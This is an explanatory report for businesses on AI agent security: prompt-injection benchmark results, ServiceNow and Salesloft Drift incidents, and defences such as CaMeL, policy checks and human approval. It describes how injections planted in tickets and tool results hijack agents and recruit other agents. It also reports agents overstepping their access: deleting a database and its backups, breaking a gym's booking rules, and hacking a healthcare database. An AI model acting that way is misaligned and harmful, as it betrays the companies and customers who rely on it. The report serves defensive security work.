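The automated attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged in the coding test, so even these figures don't measure how well an attacker could do after practising on Fable 5.1 and its detectors.

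Many of the successful attacks never reached Fable 5.1 because a filter for cybersecurity content redirected most requests in the coding tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, every attack that succeeded without detectors was against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijacking. Buyers should therefore ask vendors which models can answer requests, since these may include models the contract doesn't name.

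The card also compares Claude with other companies' models. After 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, the best of these was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the Claude models had no injection detectors. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard for a different test, ranks models from earlier in 2026 similarly: 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

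Buyers may find less detail about other companies' models. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not break down attack rates by type of agent. The breakdown matters because a model can resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it controlled a screen. Later models show the reverse. VentureBeat gives a rate of 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, and Fable 5.1 resisted attacks far better when controlling a screen than when coding.

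Figures from different cards are hard to compare, even for a single model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed some settings. The card for Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.2, has its own section on injections, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A company whose agent runs on that model should use those figures.

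### How much protection do the low rates give?

There is a good case that these defences now prevent most attacks. In the Gray Swan benchmark, none of the saved attacks on agents that call tools, the kind Pellworth has, worked on Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Detectors cut successful attempts on the same model's coding agent by more than three quarters, even with the stronger attacker. Real attackers also face more obstacles than Shade, because they usually don't know the agent's set-up and, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

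No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, which led The Decoder to suggest that the model may have solved prompt injection for agents that use a browser. The September card reports a similar result, with no successes in 110 scenarios. But without the safeguards, attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of those 110 scenarios. OpenAI, which also sells browser agents, said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

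The two coding tests are the best evidence against relying on a low success rate. They used the same 40 scenarios and differed mainly in that Gray Swan had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%. With detectors it rose from 0.4% to 18.2%, and the attacker eventually broke all 40 scenarios. Anthropic fairly calls the second test a stress test with unusually generous conditions for the attacker, but a buyer who had seen only the first result would have thought Opus 5 nearly safe.

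A low success rate is still useful, because most attackers who write to Pellworth will use text they found somewhere, and a model that resists known attacks will ignore nearly all of it. The rate gives much less assurance against someone willing to spend a week attacking one company, and an agent that can pay refunds may attract such people. To guard against them, Pellworth needs limits on the agent that hold even when an injection succeeds.

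### One per cent, two hundred times

A small success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that 200 in a row fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt.

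Real attempts aren't independent, and measured results differ a lot from this formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. With detectors on, Shade's 2.1% success rate per attempt implies that it would break Fable 5.1's coding agent in about 98% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but it did so in only 45%.

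The formula overshoots because it uses an average success rate, when some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard. Many of the successes therefore come from the same few scenarios. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one agent in a hundred and never on the rest. The average rate would be 1%, but 200 attempts on an agent picked at random would still have only a 1% chance of at least one success.

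The chance of success can also change between attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed next time, which can raise the overall chance above the formula's prediction. A defender who notices the early failures can lower it by blocking the sender or fixing the weakness. The net effect depends on how quickly each side learns, so a company can't work it out from a published rate.

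Failures at different companies are also correlated. Pellworth's vendor runs the same product, probably with the same model and similar instructions, for several hundred businesses. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked once on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker could test emails on one of the vendor's customers, or on their own account, and then send one that works to all the other customers in an afternoon.

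## What can go wrong through the tools and credentials an agent holds?

An agent's tools and credentials limit what a successful injection can do, but they can also lead to losses without one. An employee can ask the agent for records she isn't allowed to open, or a thief can steal the agent's keys without ever interacting with it. In most such cases, the tools work as designed.

### Whose rights does the agent use?

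When an employee asks an agent to look something up in another system, the agent can get access in two ways. It can use delegated rights, which let it act as that employee and reach only what she can. Or it can use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person and gives the agent the same rights whoever is asking.

Suppose Pellworth also lets its staff ask the support agent questions. A junior salesperson is allowed to open invoices for her own customers but not for her colleagues' customers. The agent connects to the accounting system with its own credential, which opens every invoice, so she can get any invoice by asking for it unless the vendor's software separately checks what she may see. If the agent used her access rights instead, the accounting system would block every invoice she isn't allowed to open, however she worded the request.

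The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies gives a more serious example. An organisation gives an agent write access to all files on company devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. The employee could not have deleted the logs himself, and he needed no hidden text or technical skill to get the agent to do it.

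Companies often use service accounts anyway because they are quick to set up. According to *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026), developers rushing to get a demonstration working use broad keys and accounts with far more access than the task needs, and the same permissions then go into production. Pellworth has a better reason, since its agent mostly answers outsiders. The café owner has no account in the accounting system, so she has no permissions there for the agent to use.

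Delegated rights also have a weakness because the person who starts the agent may not be the person whose text influences it, as the table shows.

| Situation | Agent uses the employee's rights | Agent uses a shared service account |
|---|---|---|
| A junior employee asks for records she may not open | The other system refuses | She gets them, unless the agent's software checks her rights |
| An administrator asks about a record containing an attacker's text | The attacker may gain the use of the administrator's rights | The attacker may gain the use of the account's rights |
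| An outsider emails the agent and no employee is involved | There are no employee's rights to use | The email may trigger anything the account allows |

### How one ServiceNow agent enlisted another

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated the problem with an administrator's rights. He tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests such as IT problems. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started them.

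Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and planted a prompt injection in the description of one of that user's tickets. An administrator then set an agent to work on the ticket. This agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it called on a second agent that could also create and change records. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the planted one, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give an attacker's account the administrator role.

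Both agents come with the product, and neither was malicious. (TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes malicious agents that recruit more powerful ones.) The two agents could work together because ServiceNow puts agents that share a channel, such as its standard chat window, into one team and lets them find each other. AppOmni found that companies often don't realise this. A reviewer who looked only at the first agent would have judged it nearly harmless, but it could use all of its team's capabilities.

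The same risk arises wherever one agent acts on another's output without checking it. In RK's example, a model summarises an untrusted document and hands the summary to an agent with write access to a live system. The document's author then has some influence over that system, although nobody decided to grant it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior" under certain default settings, but he found that alarming. As with PipeLeak, the vendor left customers to find and change a risky default. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of behaviour, so it has an interest in publicising the risk, but ServiceNow's reply confirms that the agents do work this way. No victims are known, and the AI Agent Index, a university database of agent products, lists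 the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

In *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project.

### A weak identity check that an agent made critical

When an agent acts with a user's rights, anyone who can impersonate that user can use those rights through the agent. Costello's other ServiceNow finding, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, began with two mistakes in how ServiceNow checked who was making a request. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside software send messages to its agents. These connections used the same secret key for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. Anyone who had the key and knew an administrator's email address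 could pose as that administrator without a password or a second login step.

Costello judged these mistakes fairly minor by themselves. An attacker could have sent IT staff a message that seemed to come from a colleague, but couldn't have seen the reply. The flaw became critical because ServiceNow also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and their roles. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The attack worked as long as the example agent was active, even if the company wasn't using it.

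In this attack, the model received a request that appeared to come from an administrator and that an administrator was entitled to make, so nobody had to deceive the model. The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later on most of the systems it hosts and also removed the example agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install an update. When ServiceNow disclosed the flaw in January 2026, it said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix, according to CyberScoop. AppOmni cautions that the fix covers only this flaw. Customers may still have powerful agents and weakly protected connections they set up themselves.

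### Permissions that nobody has reviewed

An agent can keep using a permission after a company withdraws it, because some software checks permissions only when the agent starts and then relies on that result. Suppose Pellworth's finance manager notices odd refunds and, at noon, withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds. If the vendor's software last checked permissions when the agent started at nine, the refunds may continue until the agent restarts.

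The six agencies describe how an attacker could use such a stale approval. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without a thorough review, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on its stored approvals, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The organisation has also failed to separate its agents properly, so the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

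An agent's access rights also accumulate. A company leaves a tool connected after the project that needed it ends, or a supplier adds a function to a tool the agent already uses. Neither event looks like a decision to give the agent more power, so it may not prompt a review.

An excessive permission of this sort made possible the disclosed case that comes closest to an attack through finance tools. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that ServiceNow's own security team talked an agent into changing employees' salaries in an internal test in 2025. The agent was meant to answer routine HR requests, but it could also call a function that changed pay records, and no control prevented it from doing so. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in an interview with another outlet.

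The account is second-hand and gives little detail, but it comes from an executive with little reason to invent an embarrassing story about his own company. Casey advises treating any change to an agent's tools, model or instructions like a change to production software, with tests and formal approval before it goes live. For an agent that answers questions about leave, Cross recommends read-only access to leave balances and no ability to change pay.

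*ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that another ServiceNow executive, Bhakti Pitre, used to explain when a company should shut an agent down. An agent that may offer discounts of 10% starts offering 100% after an injection. This could happen if the 10% limit is only in the agent's instructions, which a successful injection can override. If the pricing software rejects anything higher, the agent can't grant a larger discount, whatever the model outputs. Pellworth should therefore find out whether the payment software enforces the £250 limit on refunds or the limit is only in the agent's instructions.

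### Tools that mislead the model

Tool descriptions can also mislead an agent. The model chooses a tool by its description, which the company offering the tool usually writes. The six agencies warn that misleading descriptions make an agent's choices unreliable and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A supplier could therefore get agents to call its tool more often, and send it more data, by praising the tool in its description.

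Suppose Pellworth connects an address checker from an outside supplier. The tool needs only an address, but its description could specify the whole customer record as input. The model has no independent way to check whether the tool needs all that data, and may well supply it. Customer data would then go to the supplier through an ordinary tool call that Pellworth had approved.

A tool's results can also contain instructions to the model, so every connected tool is a possible source of indirect injection. An attacker can do this without breaking into a genuine tool. The agencies describe "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate name or a similar one, hoping that a developer or an agent will pick the wrong one. They also point out that some tools and agents load new software packages as they run. A company that reviewed such a tool when it signed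 the contract may be running different code a month later.

### From a minor tool to approved payments

The agencies combine most of these faults in an invented case about procurement, the department that buys goods and services for an organisation:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and stored contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
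2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and to trust its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses.
4. Through that tool, the attacker gains the use of the agent's permissions and sends it carefully worded requests.
5. The agent alters contracts and approves payments, and no alert goes off.

The agencies don't explain how an attacker who controls a small tool gains control of the agent's permissions, but it could happen in at least two ways. The attacker could put instructions in the tool's results and rely on the model to follow them. Or, if the agent passes its own credential to the tool with each request, the attacker could copy the credential and use it directly. A model that resists injected instructions would help only against the first attack.

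Access to both contracts and payments is especially dangerous because clerks normally check payments against the contract. An attacker who can only approve payments has to get past that check, but one who can also edit the contract can first raise the price or change the supplier's bank details so that the payment matches. Companies have long given the two jobs to different people for this reason, and giving one agent both permissions removes this protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

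The other agents make the loss harder to stop. If an accounts agent pays whatever the procurement agent approves, it adds a step without adding a real check. The organisation's one review couldn't have found this problem, because the other agents started relying on the procurement agent only after that review.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen keys and no injection

In August 2025, thieves stole an AI chat agent's credentials from its vendor and used them to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Because they had the credentials, they didn't have to deceive the agent.

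Krebs on Security (2025) describes Drift, an agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, as the technology behind an AI chatbot on many corporate websites. Companies connected Drift to their customer records by issuing it tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without knowing the user's password. Anyone who holds such a token can usually use it, and a second login step offers no protection because the login has already taken place.

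The theft took months to prepare and about ten days to carry out:

- March to June 2025: The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing software code. They downloaded material, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and took customers' tokens, according to the company's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.
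- 8 to 18 August: They used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems.
- 20 August: Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security points out, gave no sign that anyone had stolen the tokens.
- 26 August: Google published a warning about the thefts.
- 28 August: Google extended the warning to every system connected to Drift. The attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
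- 7 September: Salesforce and Salesloft were connected again, SecurityWeek reports.

Google's warning, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data, including records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which Google thinks was their main aim. A customer who had pasted a password into a support ticket could therefore face a second break-in elsewhere. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though not all of them necessarily lost data.

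Salesloft said a weakness in Drift was not the cause, because the attackers had started with the GitHub account. That may be true of the chatbot's own software, but the attackers obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft had not explained at the time how the attackers got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why it stored the tokens there.

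Pellworth is in much the same position as Drift's customers. Its vendor holds credentials for several hundred companies, so an attacker could find it worthwhile to spend months trying to steal them. A better model, careful instructions or a filter on incoming email would not protect against this kind of theft. The damage would depend mostly on what each stolen credential gave access to and how soon somebody cancelled it. A website chatbot seems to have no need to export thousands of support cases, and a token without that permission would have been much less useful to the thieves.

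### Damage with no attacker

An agent can also misuse its access while doing an ordinary task. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted the next day that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it.

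The directorate treats the case as specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. In a business example from its joint guidance, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts.

In the gym case, the agent was working for a customer, and its actions harmed the gym and another customer. Companies can therefore suffer this kind of damage without using agents themselves. If a restaurant's purchasing agent places orders in Pellworth's web shop, Pellworth can't control the agent's instructions and has to rely on the shop's checks.

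Fortune (2026) reports that one agent ran into a credential error and deleted a company's production database, along with all backups of its customer data, in nine seconds. The agent could do this only because it had access to both the live data and the backups. Companies keep backups in case they lose the live data, so no single credential should be able to delete both. At Meta, an internal agent exposed sensitive user data with no outside attacker involved.

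It is unclear how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, including Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies find these cases alarming. The collection is still evidence that the problem goes well beyond a few famous accidents. It can't show how likely an accident is at any one company, because that would require knowing how many agents ran without causing damage.

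Some recent agents have gone beyond the access their owners gave them. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites examples including an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. O'Flaherty found that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. Narrower credentials would have prevented the nine-second deletion, but they protect less against an agent that looks for security flaws in systems it was never meant to enter.

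## Which controls limit the damage when the model is deceived?

Training and detectors lower the chance that an attacker deceives the model. Other controls limit what the attacker gains if the deception succeeds, and they still work then because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model writes.

### Two rules about dangerous combinations

A company can start by not giving any one agent a dangerous combination of abilities, such as what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the external communication. But a company that connects tools from several vendors can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can prevent that.

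The trifecta covers only the theft of data and not, for example, a false refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases too. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change state (by editing records or moving money, for example) or communicate externally.

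An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant could follow the rule by letting it read email only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled any two of the properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them could change only unimportant things, such as a test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

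On that reading, Pellworth's agent would have all three properties even if it lost access to every customer record, because the payment service is a sensitive system. The rule therefore calls for Pellworth to supervise the agent but doesn't specify which actions a person should check. Meta acknowledges that people may approve requests blindly and that the rule doesn't address agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions.

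The rule also applies per session. A new session starts with an empty context window, but a hostile note in the CRM is still there, so a company whose staff paste customers' messages into the CRM has to count its own database as an untrustworthy input.

### Narrow tools with limits outside the model

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A limit on refunds, for example, would go in the payment software rather than in the agent's instructions.

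Suppose Pellworth's refund tool accepts an amount and a card number. A deceived model could enter the wrong values for both. A narrower tool accepts only an invoice number and a line on that invoice. The payment software then looks up what the customer paid for that line and returns the money to the card that paid. The model can still request the wrong refund, but it can't choose the recipient or inflate the amount. The software also needs to limit total refunds per customer and per day, since a deceived agent could otherwise make many small ones.

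OpenAI suggests judging an agent by the most serious result it can cause before another independent decision is made. For the original Pellworth agent, that could be a long series of £250 refunds or the whole invoice archive emailed to a stranger.

Limits on amounts can't catch everything. In an example from the same guide, an invoice agent detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. Giving the agent a tool that pays only invoices already approved, instead of a general payment tool with a spending cap, would prevent this.

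### Separate models for reading and acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
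|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | In a request, cause the wrong choice from the list; in the results, nothing |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer | Make the answer for that document wrong |
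| Dual model | One model calls tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Change the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and software runs it on the untrusted data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

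The map-reduce design suits invoice handling. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads the files and sends the email, an attacker can put instructions in one file that cause the model to send other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but they could do the same by submitting a real invoice.

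In the dual-model design, the two models exchange placeholders. For example, when the reading model finds an email address in a message, software stores the address under a label. The acting model can then instruct the software to send a message to the address stored under that label, without seeing the address or any text around it.

An attacker can still deceive the reading model. If the model drafts a reply to a hostile email, the draft may contain private data from other messages it was reading, or new instructions aimed at the recipient. Separation therefore protects the choice of actions better than the content of messages, and the reading model should receive only the private data its task requires.

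### Restricting the ways out

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages, so search results may be out of date or missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, this means no live request leaves the company's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, which addresses the last part of the trifecta.

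Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model, so a hostile file can still cause a wrong answer. It also doesn't automatically switch off connected apps in company-managed workspaces, so an administrator has to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI considers write actions riskier than read actions because an attacker may be able to see what the agent wrote. Costello's ServiceNow demonstration exposed a confidential ticket in this way.

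Pellworth can't close every outbound channel, because its agent has to answer customers. Pellworth can restrict replies to the address on the customer's account and remove links and images. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. To prevent that, software has to check each message and track where its contents came from.

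### A policy check on every tool call

A policy check is software that intercepts each tool call and checks it against a set of rules before it runs. Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule. The software always blocks some calls and always requires others, such as a notice to everyone invited after the agent moves a meeting. It lets safe calls through silently and refers doubtful ones to a person. In a formal model, this approach blocked the unsafe sequences and still allowed useful ones. The researchers have not yet tested it in a working product.

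A vendor can truthfully say that it checks every tool call even if its rules let most harmful calls through, so the quality of the rules matters a great deal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four checks against 33 variants of harmful calls. A list of permitted tools let through 27, basic checks on the arguments let through 18, and more careful argument checks let through 6. A check that allowed only what the user's task required let through one.

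In another test of the strictest check, two small open models faced fixed attacks. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of cases, respectively, and the check let an attack through in 1.3% and 7.7%. Most of the attacks that got through misused permitted actions, such as by sending a false report or an approved email with a fraudulent link. More checks on the calls' arguments can't eliminate this misuse.

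Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tried to reduce the work of writing rules. Their system uses a model to turn a company's written policy into rules, which ordinary software then enforces in microseconds. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, it produced three rules:

- The agent may send money only to people the user named or has paid before.
- It may use only passwords that the account holder supplied.
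- It may not change anything unless the user asked for a change.

The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 0%, although the agent still attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 cases. Without attacks, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks, down from 79.2%. This drop was measured on only 16 tasks, so the true drop could be much larger or close to zero.

In one refused task, the user asked the agent to pay an ordinary bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which is also where an attacker would put a false one. The rule couldn't distinguish real account numbers from false ones, so it blocked both. A company that pays new suppliers from emailed invoices would often have this problem.

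The 0% figure also leaves out some unwanted payments. In 8 of the 288 cases, the agent responded to an injection by paying someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. With another model, such payments came to $41,250 over 140 cases, mostly in one case where the agent sent four instalments of $10,000. An attacker who isn't a known payee gains nothing from these payments, but the user still loses the money.

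Rules can also stop the agent from doing its job. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a policy to verify customers before doing anything became a rule that blocked the tools needed to verify them. When the researchers left out the automatic checks that catch such errors, 8 of 14 rules for an airline agent and 3 of 5 for a shop agent could never work properly. Companies should try new rules on recorded cases before relying on them.

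Progent, a rival system, writes its rules from each user's request. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it cut the attack success rate to 5.6%, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when not under attack. Most of the successful attacks occurred on requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the payee. Progent's developers report better results, including no successful attacks with handwritten rules.

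### Tracking where data came from

A policy check can make finer decisions if software has recorded the origin of each piece of data. *LivePI* (2026), for example, describes a check that considers whether the agent has already read untrusted content, as well as the tool and its arguments. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further and combines this tracking with separate models:

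1. A model that sees only the trusted user's request writes a short program for the task.
2. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them.
3. Software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the company's policy.

For instance, if a user asks for a contract summary, a sentence hidden in the contract can distort the summary but can't add a step that emails it elsewhere. Even when the program includes an email step, the policy can block it from sending a confidential value to an address taken from an untrusted document.

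Willison considered CaMeL the first real progress on prompt injection after two and a half years of discussion. Aljumaily and colleagues report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point loss is not a safe guide for other products, because Yu and colleagues report losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. *AgentGuardian* (2026) adds that such systems may require more extensive changes to the surrounding software.

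CaMeL also assumes it can write the program from a trusted request, but Pellworth's agent starts with an email from a stranger. Pellworth could instead decide in advance which steps a refund dispute may involve, so that the email provides only the details.

*Flowsh* (2026) tracks data handled by agents that use a command line and asks for approval when an action would create an unsafe flow of data. In 39 of 45 attacks that reached the model, the first approval request concerned the attack itself rather than a harmless step. But when nobody was available to approve requests and the system refused them all, agents completed only 58.8% of office-type tasks, down from 88.2%.

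Some of this loss of usefulness may be hard to avoid. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects the loss, and found that improving it can recover only part of what is lost. The rest depends on "declassification", meaning reliable rules for when software may release protected data. The café owner's invoice is confidential, so Pellworth needs such a rule even to show it to the owner, who is entitled to see it.

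### What a person can approve

Human approval can stop an attack when the action itself is visibly dangerous. An email to an unknown address with forty customers' details attached looks wrong to almost anyone who reads it. Approval is also flexible, since a clerk can recognise a legitimate exception that the rules don't cover.

Human approval works less well when the danger comes from earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A hostile note from a supplier makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and tool are approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the person reviewing the request has no reason to refuse.

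The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 960 such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
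| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Organising it may or may not have helped further, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where attacks are rare and most requests should be approved.

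The study's design principles give a practical test of whether consent means anything. The approver should see:

- the original instruction or restriction, in the user's own words
- the exact action and recipient, as recorded by software and not as described by the agent
- the combined effect of this action and earlier steps
- the evidence for that effect, including any gaps in it

The approval should apply only to the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment afterwards, the software has to ask for approval again.

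Frequent approval requests weaken human review, because people get used to clicking yes. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who misses at least one harmful request in ten and misses more when tired. With no policy check behind the reviewer, an attacker who fully controlled the model always got a severe action through by asking repeatedly. Even when the reviewer never tired, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of cases. Having the software refuse all requests beyond a set number per task reduced this risk. These results depend on assumptions about reviewers, not observations of real ones, but small chances of error add up over repeated requests, as they do over repeated injections.

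Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive customer records and then asks to send a message. Even if the request is refused, the agent has already read the records, and the data may leave by another permitted route.

### Pellworth's refunds, rebuilt

Suppose someone posing as the café's bookkeeper sent Pellworth a message with a hidden instruction to collect other customers' invoices and email them to an outside address. A salesperson pasted the message into the café's CRM notes. Months later, the café's owner disputes her £180 installation charge.

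In the original design, one model reads the note and also holds the invoice and email tools. If the injection works, nothing else prevents the theft. A rebuilt version divides the work:

| Step | What the hostile note can still do | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches the email to the café's account and fixes that account for the whole case | Nothing | Customers who write from a new address wait for staff |
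| A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form: invoice number, disputed line and a reason from a list | Nothing, because this model doesn't read the notes | Unusual requests go to staff |
| Another model without tools reads the notes and answers whether they support the complaint: yes, no or unclear | Make the answer wrong | Other useful details in the notes are ignored |
| Ordinary code looks up the invoice, within the café's account only | Nothing | The agent can't investigate related accounts |
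| A clerk approves the refund, and the payment software works out the amount and returns it to the original card | Make a false complaint look better supported | Refunds are no longer instant |
| Software fills in a standard email and sends it to the address on the café's account | Nothing | Replies are less personal |

The theft fails at the third step because the model that reads the note can pass on only "yes", "no" or "unclear", even if it is completely deceived. None of these answers can carry an attacker's address or a request for another customer's invoice. Even if a programming error let more text through, the lookup would open only the café's invoices and the reply would go only to the café. Pellworth's accounting credential opens every invoice, so the software in front of it has to enforce the limit on lookups, and Pellworth would need to test that it does.

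The café owner still gets her £180 refund. The clerk sees the owner's email, the invoice line, the amount and the card that will receive it, along with a warning that the answer from the notes relies on unverified text. At the study's median of 33 seconds per decision, 60 refunds a day would take about half an hour of staff time.

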